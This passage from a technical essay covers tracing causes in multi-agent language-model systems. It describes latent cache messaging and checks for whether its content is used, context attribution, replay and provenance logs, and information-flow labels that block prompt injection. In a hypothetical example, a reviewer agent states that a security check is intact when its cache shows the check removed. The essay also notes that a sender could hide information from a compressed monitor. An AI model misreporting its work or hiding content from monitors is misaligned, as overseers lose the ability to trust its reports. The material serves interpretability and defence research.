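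A key-value cache is a much larger message. At every layer, attention computes two vectors for each position in the text: a key, which affects how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which is what they receive from it. Software stores these vectors in a cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, gave two models the same question and trained a small network, the fuser F, to turn the sender's cache into a correction to the receiver's:

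new cache = C_receiver + F(C_receiver, C_sender)

Both language models stay frozen during training. To align them, the software re-encodes each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's tokenizer and pairs layers by counting back from the last. A gate at each layer controls whether the correction applies there. The method, C2C, scored 3.1–5.4 percentage points higher than exchanging text messages and was 2.5 times faster on average. In one comparison, merging the caches took 90 milliseconds, while writing a text message took 1,312.

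Much of C2C's gain doesn't depend on the sender being a different model. On a science quiz, the receiver scored 39.2% alone, 50.6% with a copy of itself as the sender, and 52.6% with a different model as the sender.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a training-free method in which the sender also reasons without text. After processing its prompt, an agent takes the vector from the network's final layer, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and uses the result as its next input. The matrix, computed from the model's own input and output embeddings, moves the vector back into the range of ordinary token embeddings. The agent repeats this step, typically 40 to 80 times, then passes its whole cache to the next agent, which prepends it to its own. Only the last agent writes text.

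Zou and colleagues report average gains of 14.6% over a single model and 2.8% over the same sequence of agents using text, with answers about four times as fast. Across the 24 comparisons they list for this sequence, the latent version beats text by about 1.5 percentage points on average but does worse in four.

By July 2026, Liu's survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) had compared 18 such systems. Several newer ones change how much the agents send or how they align it. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts the sender's final-layer vectors with a rotation that it calculates directly, without training, and places the results before the receiver's input. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sends only selected parts of the cache, and extends LatentMAS to models that keep other kinds of internal state alongside a cache. *Thought Blocks*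 (2026) produces a latent message in one step instead of one vector at a time. This reduced the cache loaded while writing an answer from 58.29 MB with LatentMAS to 8.35 MB.

### Where derivatives can cross

In LatentMAS, every step from the first agent's activations to the probabilities of the last agent's first word is differentiable, so attribution patching can work across agents. Agents that share weights also share feature directions. Attribution graphs might be less reliable here, because they rely on transcoders trained on activations from ordinary text, and the latent steps have no tokens.

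The path ends at the last agent's sampler, so an investigator again needs the estimators for sampled text to find out how the first agent's activations affect anything that happens after the answer, such as a merge.

The other designs are also continuous only in part:

- CIPHER's blends change smoothly, but a reply ends when the token nearest to the latest blend is the end token. A tiny change in the probabilities can therefore make a message abruptly longer. The last step, converting the final reply to text, has no useful derivative either.
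- In Ramesh and Li's method, derivatives pass from A's activation through B's remaining layers, and stop when B samples its answer.
- C2C's gates are smooth during training but either open or closed afterwards. Derivatives still pass from the sender's cache through the open gates, so a closed gate removes one layer from the message without breaking the rest of the chain.

Training doesn't necessarily use all the gradients that a differentiable design makes available. *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffMAS, which trains a chain of agents that all add to one cache. The paper's equations let gradients reach every agent. According to its diagram of the training procedure, however, the earlier agents write to the cache without gradient updates, and training changes only a small set of added weights in the final agent. If so, the final agent learns to use the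 cache better, but the earlier agents don't learn what to put in it.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, DiffMAS solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 17 for LatentMAS and 15 for a single model. Some of that gain may come from the extra training on mathematics rather than from communication.

The analysis by Yu and colleagues is still useful for attribution over long chains. If each agent replaced the incoming vector with a new one and at least halved the gradient in doing so, the gradient would shrink to an eighth or less across three agents. When agents add to a shared cache instead, the last agent can attend directly to what the first one wrote, so distance alone doesn't weaken the gradient.

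In the code-review team, the coder could send its cache to the reviewer, but it would still have to write its file changes as text because the test runner needs code. The coder could then influence the reviewer through both the cache and the text, and derivatives would cover only the influence through the cache.

### Capacity is not information

A common argument for latent messages is that they have far more capacity than text. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 200-token message carries at most about 3,300 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, about 20 times as much. An 8.35 MB cache can hold about 67 million bits.

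These figures describe storage space. Without a sampler, the sender's activations are a fixed function of its input, so they can't contain more information than the input does. For a 1,000-token prompt, the limit is about 16,600 bits, however large the cache is. A real prompt contains much less information, because most sequences of 1,000 tokens are gibberish.

The reasoning tests by Ramesh and Li show how far a vector's capacity can exceed the information it gives the receiver. Both agents had the same prompt, so the researchers had to use two different models. With two copies of one model, the software would have replaced B's activation with an identical one, and a vector with room for 65,536 bits would have given B no information.

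Much of what a message contains may also have little effect on the receiver. Some differences between two vectors are too small to affect later computation, and others lie in directions that the receiver's weights barely respond to. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under an assumption about how networks represent concepts, latent reasoning can be 377 times as efficient as text for an 8-billion-parameter model. The small gain over text agents suggests that the receivers used little of this extra capacity, or that the tests didn't require it.

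### Swapping one cache for another

An experimenter has to change the message to find out what the receiver uses. Regenerating the message works for text but not for LatentMAS, because the sender produces the same cache every time. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, instead replaced each cache with one from a different question, which is activation patching applied to the link between two agents. The replacement is a normal cache, so a drop in accuracy shows that the receiver was using content specific to the question.

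In one test, the sender had a list that paired four made-up names with made-up words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The receiver could get the answer only from the sender's cache. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, LatentMAS was right on all 500 questions in each of three rounds. If the sender's list did not include the word, accuracy fell to 23–25%, about the level of guessing. With a cache from another question, accuracy fell to about 11%, because the receiver often gave the answer that matched the wrong list. Latent messages can therefore carry specific facts, and the receiver can use those messages even when they are misleading.

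On standard tests, where the receiver could work out the answer alone, replacing the right cache with the wrong one barely changed the score. The same model scored 93.7% on GSM8K with either cache. On medical exam questions, setting the cache to zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping in the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4. An experimenter who tried only zeros would have wrongly concluded that the receiver relied on the sender's processing of the question.

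Across seven combinations of Qwen models and tests, Cheng and colleagues ruled out an effect larger than 2.8 points in either direction, though one combination showed a benefit of 1.5 points. They took the 2.8-point margin from LatentMAS's reported advantage over text. It is fairly generous, because that advantage is smaller in percentage points.

They also ran the made-up-names test on two other systems. KVComm, which sent the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers, scored about nine points higher with the right cache than with a wrong one. They detected no difference for C2C. Its developers had trained the fuser on text that both models could see, which may explain why it failed to transfer facts that only the sender had.

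Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, made similar swaps in LatentMAS and also tested the receiver with no message. For a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, adding the sender's message changed accuracy by only −1.00 point. This figure conceals two larger effects:

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17

A message about a different question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with one about the right question raised accuracy by 5.17 points. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both estimates had the opposite sign. The samples had 100 questions or fewer, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Using five rounds of 500 questions, Cheng and colleagues measured a benefit of only 1.5 points from the right cache for the 4-billion-parameter model.

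Even useful content may not require a separate sender. Zhang and Emu had the receiver generate a latent message for itself with the same amount of computation, and for the smaller model on GSM8K, this worked about as well as the sender's message. They also describe a finer swap that starts from the wrong message and restores the correct keys or values at selected layers and positions. If restoring one layer brings back most of the difference in the answer, that layer probably carried the relevant content.

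The effect of swapping a message is easiest to interpret when the message is separate from the rest of the receiver's state. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) sets up this separation for diffusion models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole text. Each agent keeps its own draft, so an experimenter can replace the message without changing the receiver's draft.

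Developers can also train a receiver to depend on a message's content. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) does this by rewarding the receiver for responding differently to a message from its own task than to one from another task. Without such training, a coordinator in the code-review team that can inspect the code itself might make little use of the reviewer's cache. Developers could test whether it uses the cache by substituting one from a review of a different code change.

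### Reading a message without words

CIPHER's messages are the easiest to read, since one can replace each blend with the nearest token. But this discards the less likely alternatives, which are the reason for sending blends. For example, if a blend is 70% "approve" and 30% "reject", replacing it with "approve" would hide the 30%.

*HyLaT* (2026) describes a system whose agents send both text and latent vectors, and reports some basic interpretability tests. In the second round of a conversation, an agent producing latent vectors attended mostly to the other agent's latent vectors from the first round. The vectors also clustered by the dataset the question came from. This clustering shows that a message contains information about its general subject, but it doesn't reveal any specific claim. *HyLaT* also notes that attention patterns alone are not causal explanations.

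Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, went further and trained a small separate network to answer factual questions about a cache. In their experiment, a sender with private information sends a cache to another agent and makes a public statement. The software raises an alarm if the facts in the cache fit poorly with the statement. On artificial messages between Qwen agents, it detected 93.1% of substituted caches, with the alarm set to flag about 5% of genuine ones. In the code-review team, a similar check might catch a reviewer that writes in its approval that the security check is intact when its cache indicates that the check is gone.

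The reader uses a compressed copy of the cache that covers only four layers, averages over groups of tokens and reduces the numbers at each layer to 512. If a layer had 2,048 numbers per token, changes in 1,536 independent directions would leave the compressed copy unchanged, and a sender could in principle hide information there. The 5% figure applies only to genuine messages that resemble those used to set the alarm. Finding a fact in the cache also doesn't show that the receiver used it, so the reader would have to be combined with swaps.

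A simpler method of reading latent messages might miss the information. In separate tests on a small model that reasons in vectors, Wang and colleagues tried to predict whether a particular number appeared in the reference solution to a problem. A linear probe, one of the simplest methods, was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, while their network was right 76% of the time. A probe's failure to find information in a latent message is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

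### Is the exchange worth it?

People can search, quote and check text without ever seeing the model's weights. Liu considers this readability decisive for debugging, safety reviews and work with people. Anyone investigating the bad merge can search the log for "the check has moved". If the planner had sent the same claim in a cache, the investigator would have to think to ask about it and would need a reader able to find it.

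Replaying a run also requires storing every cache in the execution log, which can take tens of megabytes per message and makes part of the log unreadable.

Pham and colleagues reply that people don't necessarily need to understand the intermediate steps of a debate between models. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, but less convincing when a code change passes its tests while removing a security check, because the intermediate messages may be the only sign of a problem.

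A stronger reply is that readable text can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues point to research showing that written reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer, and that monitoring this reasoning can become less effective when training puts pressure on it. Text still has an advantage when it is the only channel, because an experimenter can then edit everything one agent passes to the next.

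Ramesh and Li suggest that latent communication could even help interpretability, because one could translate an activation by observing what a receiving agent believes after getting it. They leave this for future work. The translation would depend on the receiver, since two models may respond differently to the same vector.

Patching and resampling can already trace causes through text messages, so the main benefit of latent messages for this purpose is that attribution takes fewer runs. That saving seems too small to justify giving up readable messages when the agents make important decisions, though a developer may still want latent messages for speed.

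As a compromise, *Thought Blocks* suggests latent messages for frequent internal exchanges and text where people need to audit the system. The planner and coder could then exchange caches while the reviewer writes its verdict as text. Sending both on the same link is riskier, because the coordinator might respond to something in the reviewer's cache that the written review doesn't mention. To check, an experimenter can keep the written review fixed and swap only the cache. If the merge rate changes, the coordinator's decision depends on more than the written review.

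## Tools, code, retrieved documents and shared memory as nodes

Much of the influence in the code-review team passes through parts that have no activations to swap: the files, the test runner, the notes file, and a search tool that determines which old documents the reviewer sees. How to trace causes through each part depends largely on whether a second run gives the same result.

| Node | Input and output | Same result on a rerun? | Suitable method |
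|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner or other code | Files in, results out | Yes, if the clock, random numbers and other inputs stay the same | Reading the code; rerunning with edited inputs |
| Search tool | Query in, a few passages out | Usually, if the document collection hasn't changed | Gradients for the ranking; removing passages for the answer |
| Notes file | Old version and a write in, new version out | Yes | Version history; changing one version |
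| External service | Request in, response out | Often not | Recorded responses; a simulated copy |
| Person | Message in, reply out | No | Holding the reply fixed |

### Code and the test runner

Ordinary code is the easiest node to explain because an investigator can read exactly what it does. Suppose the team's software decides when to log users out with these lines:

```
1  limit = 30
2  if remember_me:
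3      limit = 60
4  banner = "Welcome"
5  expired = idle > limit
```

Program slicing, which Mark Weiser first defined, finds the lines that may affect a chosen value at a chosen point. The slice for `expired` on line 5 contains lines 1, 2, 3 and 5, because the banner doesn't affect its value. This is a static slice, which covers every possible input. A dynamic slice covers a single run and is usually shorter.

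The shorter, dynamic slice can omit the cause. Suppose a user ticks "remember me", a bug elsewhere loses the setting, and the software logs the user out after 45 minutes. Line 3 never ran, so the dynamic slice contains only lines 1 and 5. The investigator needs the static slice to see that line 2 should have raised the limit. Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, so they can miss a cause in the same way.

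Slicing shows which lines of code could matter. To find out whether a particular line did, the investigator changes it and reruns the tests. One run per change is enough for a deterministic program, but a language model needs many.

Such changes often have either no effect or a sudden one. Suppose a test checks that a user idle for exactly 30 minutes, without "remember me", is still logged in. It passes because 30 > 30 is false. If the coder adds a single character, turning `>` into `>=`, the test fails. The same edit changes nothing for a user idle for 10 or 50 minutes.

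This test fails when the limit on line 1 is below 30 and passes when it is 30 or more. As with sampled text, the derivative is zero on either side of the step, but a deterministic program has no randomness to average over. The investigator can instead search for the step by halving the range with each run. Six runs are enough to find it among 64 whole-minute values.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, counted how often small edits to tool code leave test results unchanged. They built six small agents that each took an unsafe action, such as sending an invoice in the wrong currency, and added a guard to each tool to block it. They then made 192 versions of the guarded tools, each with one small edit, and ran them on the recorded inputs. In 110 versions, the edited code never ran or the guard's decision stayed the same. Another 31 changed only details that the tests didn't check, such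 as a status label, and 51 changed a test's result. If an edit to a line has no effect on one input, that is therefore weak evidence that the line doesn't matter.

The bad merge could pass its tests if every test logs in as an authorised user. The security check then never blocks anyone, so deleting it changes no result.

### Why a document was fetched

A retriever, the search tool for a language model, typically uses a small neural network to convert the query and every document into vectors. It scores each document by its similarity to the query and passes the top few to the language model. The reason a document scored well is separate from its effect on the answer, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured both.

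The retriever was analyzed with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient at points between a blank baseline and the real text, much as EAP-IG does between two prompts. Both retrievers tested relied heavily on nouns and names and often matched keywords, although they use vectors in order to compare meanings.

Gradients explain a document's score, but the model sees the document only if that score makes the cut-off. If the reviewer's search returns five documents and an old design note ranks fifth with a score of 0.71, a new document scoring 0.72 would push the note out, even with the note and the query unchanged. An explanation of why the reviewer saw the note therefore has to include the documents it outscored.

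Randl and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much each of ten documents in the prompt affected the answer, keeping the original answer fixed and measuring how its probability changed. Depending on the dataset and models, the retriever's top document was not among the three most influential in 16–77.5% of queries, and the most influential document ranked below the retriever's top three in 15–83%. The documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, so the figures may differ for long files, but a high search rank is clearly poor evidence that a model used a document.

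### Removing passages at random

Context attribution measures how parts of a prompt affect a response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most later work uses as a baseline. It distinguishes passages that cause a statement from passages that support it. If the reviewer misreads a design note and writes something false, the note caused the statement, but no passage supports it.

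ContextCite keeps the response fixed and works in three steps:

1. Remove a random subset of the passages, keeping each one with probability one half, and compute the probability p that the model would give the original response.
2. Repeat this with other random subsets.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which passages were present:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

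Here vᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that passage's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets small weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few passages. Using LASSO also saves computation. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

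To test ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring passages and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also removed random sets of passages and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the resulting probabilities. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline, including attention weights, which did nearly as well on one model and badly on another. When they planted a malicious instruction in the context, it received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

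Later methods mostly reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up removing passages one at a time, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model that uses attention weights to predict the effects of removal, so a new prompt needs no removals. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are needed to approximate all the one-at-a-time effects with a mathematical guarantee, assuming the model's behaviour is stable in a certain sense.

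### Documents that repeat each other

Removing one passage at a time misses the effect of documents that repeat each other, just as replacing one message at a time misses the effect of messages that are each enough to cause a merge. Suppose two documents both state that the security check has moved, and the reviewer approves with probability 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing either document alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each scores zero.

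Random removal handles this better because it sometimes removes both documents. On the scale ContextCite uses, a probability of 0.9 is 2.2 and a probability of 0.1 is −2.2. Averaged over whether the second document is present, including the first raises the result from 0 to 2.2, so each document gets a weight of 2.2. The fit predicts 3.3 with both documents present, when the true value is 2.2, but it identifies the right documents.

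This advantage fades with more copies. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are absent, which with five copies happens in one of 16 random subsets on average. Each weight falls to 4.4/16, or about 0.27, which LASSO may shrink to zero. Shapley values divide the effect of 4.4 equally and give each copy 0.88.

Scores of zero can also mean the model already knew the answer from training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that existing methods don't distinguish the influence of a passage from knowledge in the model's weights, and adds a second score for that knowledge. The method attributes the response to the weights if no passage has a positive score, which could be a mistake when there are many copies of the same passage. Removing all the passages at once is an easy way to check. If the probability of approval then drops to 0.1, the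 reviewer was relying on the documents.

### A notes file without loops

The notes file appears to create a loop in the system graph. The planner writes to it, the coder reads it and adds a line, and the planner reads that line before writing again. Most attribution methods need a graph without loops because they trace influence backwards and need an endpoint.

The loop disappears if every write creates a new version:

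N₀ → planner → N₁ → coder → N₂ → planner → N₃

Each version also has an arrow from the one before it, since most of the text carries over. Every arrow now points forward in time. *ChronoMem* (2026) stores agents' long-term memory roughly this way. Each write adds a permanent entry to a log, and a version is the state of the memory after a given number of entries, so the software can restore any earlier version.

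Versions also let an experimenter either change N₁ itself, which affects every later reader of the file, or change only the copy that the reviewer receives. The second intervention isolates the effect through the reviewer, much as path patching isolates one connection inside a network.

### Old notes, overwritten notes and summaries

A note in memory may affect an agent's actions long after the agent wrote it. In an example from *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), an instruction in an agent's stored memory is the main cause of a much later action that discloses private information, with a series of tool calls in between. An investigator who looked only at the last few steps would miss the instruction.

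The log of reads narrows the search, but it shows only which notes an agent received. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) separately labels whether an agent received a memory entry, whether it acted on the entry and, if so, whether the action helped or did harm. These labels depend on an interpretation of the run, so an investigator would still need to remove the entry and rerun the agent to confirm them.

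If the coder overwrites the planner's line about the security check after the reviewer has read it, the final file no longer contains the line that led to the reviewer's approval. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) moves replaced facts into a history and keeps unconfirmed and rejected claims separate from accepted ones. Databases have long kept old records and marked them as replaced, but *MoM* (2026) argues that this works less well for agents. A database identifies a record by a fixed key, while a language model has to work out from the wording whether two notes concern the same thing. If one note mentions "the login check" and another "the auth guard", the model may leave an outdated claim in place.

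Summaries are harder to trace because they merge sources. When an agent's context becomes too long, the harness often has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that each summary builds on the last and can only lose more information, and that the model writes it before anyone knows what the agent will need later. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) stores original passages and derived claims as separate types of entry and requires each claim to retain its source.

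If nobody kept such links, the investigator can treat the summary as the output of another model call and use context attribution to find which earlier messages made a given sentence in it likely, but the next agent may have ignored that sentence.

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much recent messages still influence an agent's next action after they are summarised. They sampled the next action 24 times under each version of the agent's history and compared the results with the actions it chose after the full history. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the difference was 0.149 when the recent messages stayed in full after an older summary, 0.233 when a new summary included them, and 0.289 when the researchers left them out. By this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of the recent messages' effect.

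A second experiment compared how the agent continued with and without a summary at 590 points where the summary had replaced recent history, restoring the agent's apps to the same state each time. With the summary, the error rate on the first action was 11 percentage points higher, and the agent more often repeated earlier requests. Repeated requests make attribution harder because the agent can use a tool to recover a fact missing from the summary.

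### Restoring more than the files

All these interventions assume that the experimenter can put the rest of the system back as it was. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, divide what must be restored into three parts: the environment, such as files and databases; the running processes, including their random-number generators; and the history the agent sees. Restoring only the files is not enough. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that undoing edits with Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, leaves running programs out of step with the files.

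Restored copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and restored each snapshot five times. The five copies behaved identically in all 24 test cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshots did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. None of the differences had changed the final score, so a check of outcomes alone would have missed them.

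Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that strict checks can exaggerate how often replays differ from the original runs. They replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Only 42 replays matched the originals in printed text, database changes and test results, but 68 matched when Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every step. Most of this 26-run gap came from trivial differences in text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. The gap shrank to four runs when they compared only database changes and test results.

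One pair of replays passed every check, although each login had produced a new token in the first replay and all the logins shared one token in the second. When the researchers added a logout step, only the second replay lost access to the account. How much an experimenter has to restore therefore depends on what the agents might do next.

Sandboxes, which are isolated copies of the environment, stop experiments from affecting the real one. *Planarian* (2026) can save and restore files, running processes and the affected data on remote services. By default, however, a rollback does not erase the agent's memory of earlier attempts. That memory helps an agent searching for a solution, but it would spoil an experiment on the bad merge, where the reviewer must have no memory of already approving the change.

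The starting point also determines what the experiment measures. Removing the planner's false note from the reviewer's prompt, while leaving the code that the coder wrote because of it, measures the note's direct effect on the reviewer. To measure its total effect, the experimenter has to restart from a point before the planner wrote it. Some edits produce impossible situations. If the experimenter changes "tests failed" to "tests passed" but leaves the broken code in place, a reviewer that reruns the tests will discover the contradiction.

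### When a recorded response becomes wrong

Many tools can't be rerun, so replay software often returns logged responses. This is correct only if the requests stay the same. Suppose the coder searched for "session timeout" in the original run, but searches for "login check" when the planner's note is removed. Returning the old results would create a run that could never have happened.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare each request with the log and stop the replay if they differ. The agents and tools run live from the intervention onwards. Across 536 failed runs, this method reproduced the original failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% when they reran everything from the start. Chawla and Koul instead select a recorded response by its position, such as the third call to a tool, and check only that the number of calls matches. This check would miss a changed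 query if the tool's responses come from the log.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) showed how quickly a log becomes invalid. It switched a coding agent to a different model about a third of the way through a task and compared the agent's later actions with the log. On average, the actions matched only the first 3–8% of the remaining log before diverging. When the same model continued, they matched the first 27% for one model and 74% for the other. The environment probably didn't cause the divergence, because rerunning 11,702 earlier actions in fresh containers gave the same success or error code 99.99% of the time. Matching codes don't guarantee matching files, but a hidden difference would affect runs with and without a model switch.

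Another option is to invent the missing response. *Firefly* (2026) returns a recorded response if the request has the same meaning, has a language model adapt one if only a detail such as the file format differs, and otherwise returns an error. About 79% of the responses were exact copies of real ones. *Gecko* (2026) uses a model to simulate all the tools. A judge that saw only these simulated runs recognised 91.3% of successes and 87.5% of failures, which is good enough to screen possible fixes. But a made-up response or an artificial error is itself an intervention, so an investigator couldn't be sure whether the agent was reacting to it or to the missing note.

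Replaying only the models can also be dangerous. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a replay mode that returned recorded model responses but sent tool calls to the real environment. Only two of ten replays finished, and one test tried to connect to the machine in the recording. A similar replay of the code-review team could merge the bad change again.

### Services and people

Unlike the test runner, an outside service has hidden code, and its data may have changed by the time of the investigation. An investigator can repeat a harmless request, such as looking up a software version, but not one that sends an email or spends money. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope, and *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* recommends isolating such services or building a reproducible imitation.

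People are even harder to rerun. If a manager approved the planner's plan, the manager can't go back to before reading it, and may answer differently if asked again because of what has happened since. Asking many other managers would show how they tend to respond to such a plan, which might be enough to redesign the team.

For the original run, the best option is to cut the analysis at the manager's reply. The investigator can trace what led the planner to write the plan and hold the approval fixed to test what followed from it. The investigator should state that any claim about whether the manager would have approved a different plan is an assumption.

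## Tracking where information came from and where it went

An investigator who suspects that the planner's note affected the reviewer's output can remove the note and rerun the reviewer. But a long run contains hundreds of other messages, files and search results that could have had an effect, and many of them may never have reached the reviewer. A provenance graph records what each call read and wrote, so it can rule these out without any reruns.

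### Entities, activities and agents

The standard vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) document *PROV-DM* (2013), which describes the history of a piece of data with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed content, such as one version of a file. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, so here the word also covers people, organisations and ordinary software. In the code-review team, the reviewer's call is an activity that used the code change, the test results and one version of the notes file, and generated the verdict. To find everything that could have affected the bad merge, the investigator follows these links backwards from the merge.

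*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extended this vocabulary with node types for prompts, model calls, responses and tools. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code, and the software records that tool's inputs and outputs as it runs. It is intended for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model picks the control settings for each layer and each decision feeds into the next. The researchers used a workflow that imitates this one to show how queries can trace a strange decision back to its prompt and the original sensor data. They did not measure how often such queries find the true source of an error.

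Most companies would start from ordinary monitoring software. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, stores each operation as a "span", with start and end times and a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define such a record for a single model call. The AI conventions were still officially in development in May 2026, according to Greptime (2026), and had changed in each of the last five releases. A more serious problem for tracing causes is that spans omit the text of prompts and responses by default, because it often contains personal data, as OpenObserve explains. An investigator might therefore learn that the reviewer's prompt had 9,000 tokens, but not whether it included the planner's note.

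### What a missing path rules out

If the log covers every channel, the run can be written as a structural causal model on the graph. Substituting backwards through the model's equations expresses the merge decision as a function of its ancestors in the graph and their noise. A document that isn't an ancestor doesn't appear in that function, so changing the document would not have changed the decision.

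For this argument to work, the graph must also include decisions to do nothing. Suppose the coder checks a web page for known security flaws and writes a warning in the notes file only if it finds one. If the page lists none, the coder writes nothing, and a log of writes contains no path from the page to the notes file. But a page that listed a flaw would have led to a warning and might have stopped the merge. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the coder's call to the version of the notes that the reviewer read, even though the call left the file unchanged.

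Unrecorded channels are another problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident in which a shared service became an unintended channel between agents in separate, isolated runs. A graph of their logged messages would have shown no connection between the agents.

A path from one item to another doesn't prove that the second derives from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. The standard leaves it to whoever records the history to decide whether something was really derived. With a language model, this is the difficult part, because everything in the prompt has a path to every word of the reply.

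### How labels combine

Information-flow control, a technique from computer security, attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as programs combine the data. A system can then check the labels before an important action, instead of searching the graph afterwards.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data for integrity and confidentiality. The simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything made from both kinds of data is untrusted. A confidentiality label can be the set of people or agents allowed to read the data, in which case combined data can be read only by those who appear in every source's set. If the planner, coder and reviewer may read a design note, and the coder, reviewer and coordinator may read a customer's complaint, then only the coder and the reviewer may read a message based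 on both.

An ordinary program's code shows which inputs a result depends on. Nothing comparable is available for a language model, so the usual rule gives its output the combined label of everything in its context. In the code-review team, suppose that the user's request is trusted and that the coder looks up one public web page, which is untrusted:

| Step | Read by this step | Label of the output |
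|---|---|---|
| Planner writes a plan | User's request | Trusted |
| Coder edits the code | Plan, web page | Untrusted |
| Test runner returns results | Edited code | Untrusted |
| Coder adds a line to the notes | Coder's whole context | Untrusted |
| Reviewer writes a verdict | Change, test results, notes | Untrusted |
| Coordinator decides on the merge | Verdict | Untrusted |
| Planner starts on the next request | New request, notes | Untrusted |

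A rule that only trusted decisions may change the main code would now block this merge and probably every later one, even if the page only helped the coder spell a function's name. Security researchers call this spread of labels "label creep" or "label explosion". The labels are correct, since a path exists in every case, but they no longer help find a cause when they apply to everything.

### Hiding text from the model that plans

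One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the next action. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, stores such text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to a tool, or have a second, isolated model summarise the contents into another variable. Neither step changes the label of the first model's context. If the next action depends on the contents, the first model can request an answer in a restricted form, such as a yes or no, which carries at most one bit.

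Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running on GPT-4o. With checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against any of their designs. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers classified these as blocked, permitted by the rules or harmless. They had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a real team would have to guess which fields attackers might use.

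The checks made many ordinary tasks impossible for the basic agent, and FIDES recovered some of them. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

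On average, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with checks, and 16 points higher when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse on travel tasks, where the rules allowed many tools to run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Some failures were intended, because several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the labels are meant to prevent.

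A small amount of information can still have a large effect. If an isolated model reads the web page and can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the change is safe, that one bit may determine whether the change is merged. Restricting the answer makes it hard for an attacker to pass on new instructions, but it doesn't show that the page had little influence.

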